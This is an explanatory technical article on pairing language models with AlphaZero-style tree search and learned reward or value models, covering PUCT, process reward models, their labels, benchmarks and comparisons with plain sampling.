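# Combining language models with tree search guided by learned reward or value models

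## What did AlphaZero do, and what changes when the player is a language model?

Tree search is a method for solving problems that take many steps. A program builds a tree of possible first steps, the steps that could follow each of those, and so on. The full tree of a hard problem is far too large to explore, so the program needs a policy, which proposes next steps and gives each a probability, and an evaluator, which scores partial or finished solutions. Since about 2023, many researchers have combined tree search with language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots. The language model is the policy, and a second model, or sometimes an exact checking program, is the evaluator.

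The design comes from board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, without human games. After nine hours of training on chess, it played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion program, winning 28 and drawing 72. It beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws. In Go, it played a version of its direct predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that had trained for three days, and won by 60 games to 40. AlphaGo Zero works in nearly the same way, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the search in more detail.

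### One simulation

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. The network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each move and a number v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). DeepMind's first AlphaGo used two separate networks for this, the policy network and the value network. AlphaZero merges them into one, but the two outputs are still called the policy and the value.

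Neither output involves any looking ahead. That is the work of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of positions and spends more effort on branches that have scored well so far. For every move a in the tree, the search keeps three numbers: the prior P(a), which is the probability the policy gave the move; the visit count N(a); and the value Q(a), the average of all evaluations made so far beneath that move. One pass through the tree is a simulation, and it has four phases:

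1. Selection. From the current position the search follows the highest-scoring move, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it comes to a position the network has not yet evaluated.
2. Expansion. The search adds this position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move.
3. Evaluation. The network processes the new position once. Its move probabilities become the priors of the new branches, and v is its verdict on the position.
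4. Backup. The search carries v back up the path it took. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the new average.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, then picked a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. In matches, it played the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than Q for this choice because a high Q may come from a single overly high evaluation, while a move gets many visits only if it keeps scoring well.

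The term "Monte Carlo" refers to rollouts, in which older Go programs judged a position by playing the game out to the end with fast, partly random moves. The name remained after AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and relied on the value output alone, so that each simulation took little compute.

### The selection rule

The score in the selection phase comes from a formula with the name PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

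score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Total visits is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high probability under the policy but few visits so far. The bonus shrinks as a move gathers visits and grows slowly as the other moves gather them. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus.

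Suppose a position, or a partial piece of reasoning, allows step A with a prior of 0.6 and step B with a prior of 0.3. Other steps share the remaining 0.1 and are too unlikely to matter here. Every evaluation beneath A returns 0.4 and every evaluation beneath B returns 0.7, so B is the better step, but the search gets these values only by visiting the steps. Unvisited steps start at Q = 0, and c is 1.

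| Simulation | Visits so far (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Step followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | A (a tie; A has the higher prior) |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 0.68 | 0.42 | A |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 0.66 | 0.52 | A |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 0.64 | 0.60 | A |
| 6 | 5, 0 | 0.62 | 0.67 | B |
| 7 | 5, 1 | 0.64 | 1.07 | B |

The search visits A five times and first tries B on the sixth simulation, only because B's bonus has grown. That visit returns B's value of 0.7, and B's score jumps. The search then picks B in every simulation through the sixteenth, when B has 11 visits to A's 5 and their scores are equal at 0.80. The policy gave A twice the probability of B, but the search has given B more than twice as many visits as A.

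Two features of this example matter for language models. First, the search takes longer to try B if B's prior is lower. If the policy had given B a prior of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the search would have visited A 216 times before trying B. AlphaZero's 800 simulations would be enough to reach B. But *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tree search with language models, lists 16 to 128 simulations as typical for mathematics, so the search would end without trying the better step. Second, untried steps start at Q = 0. In Go, this means an even game, but when values are chances of success between 0 and 1, it means certain failure, so the search takes longer to try new steps.

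PUCT does not check whether evaluations are correct, so the search would shift toward B even if the 0.7 were a mistake. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging reduces this problem in AlphaZero. Conventional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the single decisive evaluation up to the top of the tree, which can carry the largest error with it. MCTS averages evaluations over many positions, so errors tend to cancel. This works when some evaluations are too high and others too low, but averaging does not remove an error that the network repeats across a family of similar positions.

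### The training loop

AlphaZero's network starts with random settings and learns from games that the program plays against itself, with MCTS choosing the moves for both sides. When a game ends, the rules give its result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets. The value output should have predicted z. The move probabilities p should have matched π, the shares of visits that the search gave to each move. In the worked example π would be 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B, and training would pull the policy's 0.6 and 0.3 towards those figures. Written out, the quantity that training reduces is

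(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the policy agrees with the search, and the third discourages large values of the network's parameters θ (the c here is unrelated to the c in PUCT). The updated network then guides the search in the next games. A search usually picks better moves than the raw policy that guides it, so the policy improves by imitating the search, and a better policy makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root of the tree so that even unpromising moves have some chance of being visited, which helps keep training from settling on a few moves too early. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess and 21 million of Go.

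To measure how much search contributes after training, Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero's bare network play its most probable move without searching. They rated the players on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The bare network reached 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo version that had defeated the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. A gap of more than 2,000 points means that the bare network would almost never beat the searching player, even though it had been trained on the results of millions of searches. However, the searching player used far more computation, processing thousands of positions per move while the bare network processed only one.

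Other fields could adopt AlphaZero's method, but not its trained networks. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### How a language model produces an answer

Given a piece of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats, so the same question can lead to different answers. Models do much better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to do this at length, writing its reasoning in a marked-off block before giving the answer. On competition mathematics it produced an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, and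 more than 18,000 on the hardest. While reasoning, the model can check a result, drop an approach and try another without any outside search.

The simplest way to use more computing on a problem is repeated sampling, which means drawing many complete solutions independently, with no evaluator steering them. Its natural measure is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct. Coverage can rise quickly with more samples. If a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest on a single attempt, averaged over many tries, and 90.0% with 64 attempts each.

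In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. To get a steady estimate for k samples, they drew a larger number N, counted the C correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of the N would include at least one correct sample, which is 1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k). With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 3, this is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Coverage rose smoothly with the number of samples on all five main test sets. On a set of real software faults, one model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

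Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. A user wants one answer, so best-of-N draws N complete solutions and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. It can't do better than the coverage of those N samples, because the evaluator only scores solutions that are already written. Tree search uses the evaluator earlier, to influence which solutions get written. This could give it an advantage over plain sampling, but a fair test has to give both methods the same amount of computation.

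### What Go supplies and language lacks

Wei and colleagues describe the usual way to apply AlphaZero's search to text. The position is the problem plus the reasoning so far, a move is the next step of reasoning, and making the move means adding that step to the text. The language model provides the priors. This mapping is simple, but AlphaZero also relied on several things that came with the game.

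AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out which moves were legal and what position each would lead to, so every position in its tree could really occur. When a language model adds a sentence to a text, the resulting text is just as predictable, but no rule ensures that the sentence is valid. The search can add a false line of algebra to a solution, and any later steps that rely on it are worthless.

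A game of Go also ends with an indisputable result. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a game stopped when both sides passed, one resigned, or the game reached 722 moves. Unless a side had resigned, a fixed counting method determined the winner. Written reasoning can be scored in a similar way only where an answer key exists. DeepSeek trained its model on such problems, comparing final answers in mathematics with the known ones and running computer programs against test cases. Someone who asks the model a new question has no key, and none can exist for an essay or a business plan. Wei and colleagues find that whether the end result can be checked reliably largely determines where search helps. With a reliable check, studies routinely report gains of 10–40% over taking the model's most probable text, while gains for open-ended writing are usually marginal.

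A language model also has far more possible moves than AlphaZero had. AlphaZero's network chose among 362 possible moves in Go (361 points on the board, and passing), 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi, and each legal move had its own branch and prior. A reasoning step of twenty tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible wordings. No program can list them all, so the search samples a few candidates from the language model, and PUCT cannot explore a step that was not sampled. Several candidates may also express the same idea in different words, which wastes visits.

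DeepSeek ran into this problem when it tried an AlphaZero-style loop. Its engineers limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. They also struggled to train a sufficiently fine-grained value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in success. Without a good value model, the loop did not keep improving the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as a failure to scale up the training and leaves open whether others could succeed. DeepSeek did find that MCTS can improve answers at the time of use when paired with a value model that has already been trained.

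Doing without a value model is possible but expensive. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers ran MCTS on a single mathematics problem and judged each partial solution by the older method of rollouts, letting the language model finish it several times. One tree took up to 20 million tokens, which cost them about $100. It also took up to half an hour, partly because of limits on their access to the model, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed about 0.4 seconds for a search of 1,600 simulations. The researchers' search also kept turning back from steps that already had the top value of 1.0, which they attributed to the exploration bonus.

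Finally, a language model learning mathematics has no opponent. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the player, so the games stay hard enough to learn from at every level. A fixed set of mathematics problems does not adjust to the model's strength. In DeepSeek's training method, the model attempts each question 16 times, and each attempt is rewarded according to how far it beat the group's average. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepMind's later system AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, made up for the missing opponent with a large number of problems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it practised on 80 million problems, and when it met an especially hard one, it trained on variants of that problem.

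### Two replacements for the final result

The missing result is the most serious of these gaps, because AlphaZero used the result both to score finished games in the search and to train the value output. Researchers have used two substitutes for it.

One is a learned evaluator, a model trained on examples of good and bad solutions to score new ones. Outcome reward models (ORMs) score only the finished solution, process reward models (PRMs) score each step, and value models estimate the chance of success from a half-finished solution. Such models can score any text, including an essay, but they can be wrong. Brown and colleagues show how much this can matter even without tree search. They gave a small language model 128 competition-style mathematics problems. As the number of samples per problem grew from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9%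 to 98.44%. When reward models or a majority vote picked the answer, the largest improvement in the share solved over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Nearly every problem had a correct solution among its samples, but the selection methods missed it more often than not. Evaluators have improved since 2024, but any search that uses a learned evaluator still has to deal with this kind of gap between generating a correct solution and selecting it.

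The other replacement is a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof by fixed logical rules. The proof must be written in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which uses a proof checker and is modelled on AlphaZero. A proof checker restores both the exact rules and the certain result, since it rejects an invalid step just as the rules of Go forbid an illegal move. It doesn't measure how promising a half-finished proof is, so a search still needs a learned estimate for that. It also works only on problems that a person or program has already translated into the formal language, which is slow work for human experts.

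## How can a model learn to score half-finished reasoning?

A process reward model (PRM) scores a half-finished solution by estimating whether each step is correct, while a value model estimates whether the solution will end in the right answer. AlphaZero needed only the value estimate, because the rules of Go determine which moves are legal. In written reasoning, the two estimates can differ, since a solution with an incorrect step can still reach the right answer.

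The equation 10 − (x − 3) = 6 has the solution x = 7. A model could start by multiplying both sides by x, which gives 10x − x(x − 3) = 6x. This is true but unhelpful, because it turns an easy equation into a quadratic that x = 0 also satisfies, and a weak language model may well finish with the wrong answer. A model could also start by removing the brackets and writing 10 − x − 3 = 6, which is false because the minus sign in front of the brackets turns −3 into +3. Correct algebra from there leads to x = 1. But a model that makes a second sign error and writes 13 − x = 6 on the next line gets the correct answer, x = 7.

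A good PRM would give the multiplication a high score and the false bracket step a low one. A value model might correctly do the reverse if the language model that finishes the solution reaches the right answer more often from the false step. A step's value therefore always depends on the policy that continues from it, whereas its correctness does not. A strong model may easily finish a solution from a position where a weak one would fail.

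### Labels from people

A PRM is usually a language model with a modified output, so that it returns a number r between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. Every step in the training data has a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and training reduces the sum over all steps of

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a correct step, the loss is 0.11 if the PRM returned 0.9 and 2.3 if it returned 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized most. An ORM is trained with the same loss, but with one label for the whole solution. Getting that label from an answer key takes almost no work, but the key doesn't show whether the individual steps are correct.

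In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI got step labels from people. The labellers read solutions by a version of GPT-4 to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. These labels still depend slightly on a step's value as well as its correctness, since "progress" is about where a step leads. Lightman and colleagues mostly removed this dependence by counting neutral steps as correct when they scored solutions.

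The labellers stopped at the first wrong step. The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Because human labelling is expensive, the researchers mainly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions. In smaller experiments, the researchers estimated that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

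The PRM then picked one solution out of 1,860 for each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its picks had the right answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The PRM and the ORM had different training data, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues repeated it with small models that all trained on the same solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results. Their explanation is that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labelling a whole solution "wrong" gives little information, while a step label shows where the error is.

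### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human labelers with rollouts. They borrowed an idea from MCTS and defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, they had a language model finish the solution several times from that step and a program compare the final answers with the answer key. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

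Suppose the model completes the solution from the false bracket step eight times and reaches x = 7 in three of them. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is 1, which marks the false step as correct. The three successes may come from a second sign slip or from going back to the original equation, but the labels are the same either way. The soft label can also mislead: if only two of eight completions succeed after the multiplication, that correct step gets 0.25, which is lower than the false step's 0.375.

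Rollouts can also mislabel correct steps as wrong. If a problem is so hard that the model finishes correctly only 5% of the time after a correct step, all eight completions will fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the step will get a hard label of 0.

Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions, then trained their PRM on the hard labels. The PRM then chose among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. With solutions from one large model, it chose a correct answer for 44.5% of the problems, against 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. With solutions from another large model, its lead was smaller, at 47.0% against 45.3% for the ORM and 45.4% for the majority vote. The labels were noisy, but they still helped and needed no human marking.

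Later researchers have produced labels in other ways. Some prompt a strong language model to check each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes another method, which bases the labels for steps of ordinary written proofs on checks in Lean.

### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N needs a single score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, because the probability that every step is correct is the product of each step's probability of being correct, given the steps before it. Wang and colleagues took the minimum, so a solution's score is that of its weakest step. A third option is to use only the last step's score.

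These choices can rank the same solutions differently. Suppose one solution has ten steps that score 0.95 each, and another has three steps that score 0.98, 0.65 and 0.98. The minimum ranks the long solution higher, by 0.95 to 0.65. The product ranks the short one higher, by 0.62 to 0.60, because every extra step lowers the product, even a sound one. The last step's score also ranks the short solution higher, and ignores its doubtful middle step. Lightman and colleagues noted the product's bias against long solutions, but it made little difference in their test, where the minimum reached 77.6% and the product 78.2%.

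The choice matters more with rollout labels, because each score already estimates the chance of final success. If a solution has a 0.5 chance of success after each of three steps, its chance of success is still 0.5, but the product of the scores is 0.125 because multiplying counts the same uncertainty three times. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team confirmed this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. For PRMs trained on rollout labels, the last step's score worked clearly better than the product or the minimum. For PRMs trained on judgments by people or a language model, the opposite held.

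However, scoring a finished solution by its last step makes a PRM work like an ORM. Some PRMs behave that way even under other scoring rules. In four that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Researchers have not settled on one rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still used the product of the step scores in its experiments with the rollout-trained Math-Shepherd model.

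A search can also combine both kinds of evaluator. Wei and colleagues describe AlphaLLM, a system that scores each point in its tree as β₁V + β₂R(PRM) + β₃R(ORM), a weighted sum of a value estimate, a step score and an outcome score. This makes the search less dependent on any one evaluator, but someone has to choose the three weights.

### How well do PRMs find errors?

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a PRM can judge steps, whereas choosing a solution with the right answer tests this only indirectly. An evaluator must identify the first wrong step in a solution or declare that there is none. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts located the first error in each, if there was one, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of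 solutions on which three experts did not agree.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error (a) and accuracy on solutions without one (b). It equals 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either accuracy is low. An evaluator that approves every solution has b = 100% but a = 0, so its F1 is 0.

The experts also found errors in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those in the hardest set. They counted missing justifications as well as mistakes that cancelled out. Even so, these errors make any label based on the final answer less reliable, most of all on hard problems.

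Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source and compared the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench. The PRM trained on 264,000 examples with human labels reached an F1 of 56.5. With 860,000 examples, the PRM trained on labels from a prompted language model reached 46.5, and the one trained on rollout labels reached 40.1. On one set of olympiad problems, the PRM trained on rollout labels approved only 41% of the flawless solutions, while the one trained on human labels approved 87%. One would expect this if training on rollout labels had led the model to treat correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

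In best-of-8 selection, the order reversed. The PRM with rollout labels averaged 65.9%, the one with a language model's labels 65.3% and the one with human labels 64.9%. The differences are small, and majority voting beat all three at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that best-of-N gives credit for any right answer, so a PRM can score lower when it correctly rejects faulty reasoning that reached a right answer. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a PRM can judge steps.

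To fix this, they kept only the examples in which rollouts and a prompted language model agreed on where the first error was, discarding about 60% of the data. PRMs trained on the filtered data reached an F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Even the larger model detected only 58% of the errors in solutions with right answers.

| Evaluator | Source of its step-checking labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
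|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM (Zhang and colleagues) | Rollouts | 40.1 |
| 7B PRM (same) | Prompted language model | 46.5 |
| 7B PRM (same) | People | 56.5 |
| 72B PRM (same) | Rollouts and language model in agreement | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, prompted | None | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B | Correctness of final answers only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

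The last four rows come from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026). TIPS is the paper's own evaluator, and o1-mini is a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. "None" means nobody trained the model specifically for this task. TIPS has 4 billion parameters and beat a PRM 18 times its size, which suggests that an evaluator's form can matter more than its size.

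### Evaluators that write a critique first

The PRMs described so far read a step and immediately return a number. TIPS first writes a critique of the solution, so it can redo a calculation or try an example before giving a verdict. In one case from Fan and colleagues, a solution claims that 0 raised to a very large positive power is 1, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. A small language model writes in its critique that this rule is correct but applies when the exponent is 0, not the base, and marks the step as wrong.

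TIPS trains this ability without step labels in the training data. The model writes a critique, a label for each step and a verdict on the whole solution, and gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Checking the steps well makes a right verdict more likely, so the reward also improves the checking. Training on 3,200 solutions raised one 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 63.8 to 77.7. Two older methods that also learn from final answers but do not write critiques scored below 30 with the same model and number of solutions. The 85.2 in the table is for a version of the model that already reasons at length.

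Fan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much a critique must reveal about the steps:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

Here H measures uncertainty, D is whether the solution is correct, R is what the model has taken in before it writes anything, and Y is the set of true step labels. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before the critique. The formula subtracts a term for the model's wrong verdicts, and then the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew which steps were correct. The guarantee weakens when a model can guess the outcome from surface features, or when the correctness of the steps does not predict the correctness of the answer. The second problem arises on olympiad problems, where many solutions have faulty steps but right answers, though TIPS still scored 80.0 on the hardest of the four sets.

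*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step labels are still particularly important on ProcessBench, where a PRM with automatically inferred labels had a very low F1. But the paper's method gives each step a probability, and the results of TIPS suggest that writing a critique makes up for much of the missing supervision.

Long reasoning creates a separate problem because recent models try ideas and backtrack when they fail. A PRM that has read only up to the failed idea will mark it as an error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, built an evaluator that writes critiques and also reads later steps and its own earlier verdicts. In their analysis, the evaluator misplaced the first error in 15.7% of cases when it was given the later steps, down from 37.6% without them. The 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM scored 75.8 on ProcessBench. During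 a search, however, the later steps do not exist yet, so the language model has to complete every candidate before GPRM can score it, which brings back much of the computation that rollouts require.

Critiques also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), one language model judged the same set of proofs under several prompts. With one prompt, the model missed almost none of the valid proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were valid. With another, 58% of the accepted proofs were valid, but the model missed 13% of the valid ones.

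ProcessBench consists of solutions by models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models make subtler mistakes. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 888 proofs by recent language models at undergraduate and doctoral level. The experts read past the first error, because long proofs often contain a harmless slip before the flaw that ruins them. They separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, which a small correction can fix. Leading models of mid-2026 then judged the same proofs. Claude-Opus-4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 79% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73% of the invalid ones. When a rejection counted only if the model also gave the right reasons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced score, 65.1. These figures probably understate how well the models do on ordinary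 proofs, since the researchers had removed proofs that were easy to judge.

Kong and colleagues reduced false approvals by running their evaluator eight times on each proof and accepting the proof only if all eight runs did. If a single run misses a fatal error half the time, and the runs are independent, all eight miss it once in 256 cases. But the evaluator also rejects more valid proofs this way. If each run accepts a valid proof 97% of the time, all eight accept it only 78% of the time. And runs of one model are not fully independent, so an error that the model consistently misses will get past all eight.

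MiniMax's *MaxProof* applies the same caution on a larger scale. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, built this system in 2026 to write olympiad proofs with its M3 model. It trained an evaluator that first assesses the key steps, then lists the errors, and only then chooses one of four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, has errors or fundamentally wrong. The reward during training was

R = 0.7 × R(errors) + 0.3 × R(verdict)

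where R(errors) measures how well the list matches a reference list. An evaluator that guesses the right verdict for the wrong reasons earns at most 0.3. MiniMax chose this form because a model that learns only to pick a verdict may do so from the look of a proof, without learning to find the errors.

The reference lists and verdicts came from a panel of other companies' leading models, which MiniMax also used to score proofs while training M3 to write them. The panel ran in three configurations, some with a grading scheme for the problem and some without. Before scoring, a model rewrote each proof in a standard format to reduce the influence of style. The final score was the lowest that any configuration gave. MiniMax cared more about avoiding false approvals than about average accuracy. When it trained its previous model, M2, with a single judge, the share of proofs that scored high in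 training but low with an independent scorer rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

MiniMax also found that when a proof left a gap, the evaluator tended to fill it in and then approve the completed argument. The instructions therefore require the evaluator to separate what the proof contains from what the evaluator inferred. MiniMax counts this among the changes that helped most.

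## How does tree search run over reasoning steps, and does it beat plain sampling?

Tree search uses an evaluator's scores for partial solutions to decide which ones the language model should continue. Its designer has to choose how much text each node holds, where the candidate steps come from, when to call the evaluator, and how to combine the scores beneath a node.

### From text to tree

A node can be as small as one token. The program can then list every option, as AlphaZero could list its moves, but a 500-token solution lies 500 levels down. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) searched over tokens only for short chatbot answers, with up to 50 options at each of 64 levels. For grade-school word problems, they made each node a sentence, so the tree had at most eight levels, with up to six options at each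 node.

A node can also hold a whole solution. Wei and colleagues describe several such systems, including LLaMA-Berry, in which the language model criticizes a solution and rewrites it, and the new version becomes a child of the old one. An ORM can score every node in such a tree, but only after the model has finished writing that node's solution.

When nodes are sentences or steps, the program samples a few continuations from the policy, drops exact duplicates and usually keeps that set for the rest of the search. Feng and colleagues varied the size of this set on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Their MCTS solved 41.6% of the puzzles with up to 6 candidates per node, 63.3% with 20, and 74.5% with 50, which took a little over twice as many tokens as 6. A wrong opening move usually ruins the puzzle, so it helps to have many openings to choose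 from. On the word problems, going from 6 candidates to 10 made no difference.

Dropping exact duplicates still leaves paraphrases. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found trees in which "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" were separate nodes, each with its own continuations. They trained a small model to recognize steps with the same meaning and merged their nodes. For best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring node anywhere in the tree, merging reduced the tokens used per grade-school problem from 2,470 to 880, and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.6%.

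The program uses the fewest tokens when it calls the evaluator right after the policy writes a step. It can also wait for a rollout to finish the solution, but this uses many more tokens. Lookahead is a compromise in which the policy writes a few more steps and the program uses the evaluator's score at the end of them to score the original step.

When a step has several scored continuations, the search can score the step by their average or their maximum. Suppose the solutions that continue from step A score 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and those from step B score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. B has the higher average (0.50 to 0.35), but A has the higher maximum (0.9 to 0.6). If the scores come from an exact check, such as running a program against a complete set of tests, the maximum is the right choice, because one success solves the problem. With a learned evaluator, the 0.9 may just be an error. Averaging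 reduces this risk, as it does in AlphaZero, but it also lowers a good step's score whenever the policy writes a bad continuation. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend the maximum for code with tests and the average for mathematics with a learned evaluator.

### Step-level beam search

The simplest widely used method has two settings, the number of partial solutions (K) and the number kept after each round (b). It needs no visit counts or backup.

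1. Sample K versions of the first step.
2. Score each partial solution with the evaluator.
3. Keep the b best and discard the rest.
4. From each survivor, sample K/b versions of the next step, which makes K partial solutions again.
5. Repeat from the scoring onwards until the solutions are finished or reach a limit on steps, then choose one of them.

If the search keeps b = 4 of K = 16 candidates at each step, each survivor gets four continuations. If b equals K, the search discards nothing and each partial solution gets one continuation, so the method becomes best-of-N. With b = 1, the search keeps a single line of reasoning and relies completely on the evaluator at every step. Smaller values of b give the evaluator more influence over what the policy writes.

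Beam search cannot recover a partial solution after discarding it, whereas MCTS can return to a neglected branch. With b = 4, the finished solutions from beam search contain at most four different first steps, and often all share the same one. Sixteen independent samples are usually more varied, so if the evaluator picks the wrong survivors early, beam search can have lower coverage than plain sampling with the same number of solutions.

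### TS-LLM, an early system with trained evaluators

The first tree searches with language models, such as Tree of Thoughts and RAP (Reasoning via Planning) in 2023, prompted a language model to rate its own partial solutions instead of training an evaluator. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites experiments in which both did worse than simpler methods such as a majority vote.

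Feng and colleagues replaced the prompts with a value model and an ORM in their system, TS-LLM. For the reasoning tasks, their policy, LLaMA2-7B, generated up to about 50 solutions to each training problem, each labeled 1 if its answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The value model learned to predict that final label from every step. This takes less compute than Math-Shepherd's rollout labels because it needs no extra completions from each step. With the same policy and search, accuracy on the word problems was 52.5% with the trained 7-billion-parameter value model and 45.8% with prompts to GPT-3.5, a much stronger general model. On the Game of 24, accuracy was 64.8% with the trained value model and 21.0% with GPT-3.5.

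TS-LLM has two searches that follow AlphaZero closely. Both use the PUCT rule and average the value model's estimates. MCTS-α runs five simulations from the current sentence, or ten in deep trees, then adopts the most visited continuation and never goes back. MCTS-Rollout starts every simulation from the beginning of the problem, so it can still abandon a bad first sentence. It stops when it has enough finished answers or uses up its budget.

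The gains from tree search look very large compared with generating a single answer, but search also generates several times as many tokens. Feng and colleagues therefore let repeated sampling generate a similar number of tokens, then chose the final answer whose solutions had the highest total ORM score.

| Task | One answer, no search | MCTS-α | Samples with ORM vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 41.4% (98 tokens) | 51.9% (561) | 52.3% (500) |
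| Game of 24 | 12.7% (76) | 63.3% (412) | 50.6% (684) |
| Logic puzzles | 48.8% (92) | 99.4% (190) | 83.2% (273) |

At these small budgets, search still clearly beat sampling on two tasks but had no lead on the word problems. The lead shrank at larger budgets. On the Game of 24, search reached 82.9% with about 4,100 tokens, against 78.5% for sampling with 4,000. With about 8,000 tokens each, both reached 84.3%. On the word problems, sampling reached 62.7% with 100 samples and 10,000 tokens, while the best search result was 61.3% with 27,800 tokens.

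The fixed sets of candidates explain part of this. When MCTS-α drew 50 answers per Game of 24 puzzle from a single tree, it solved only 69.9% of the puzzles. It needed fresh trees, with newly sampled candidates, to get above 80%. Search found good answers sooner, but plain sampling kept producing answers that were not in the tree.

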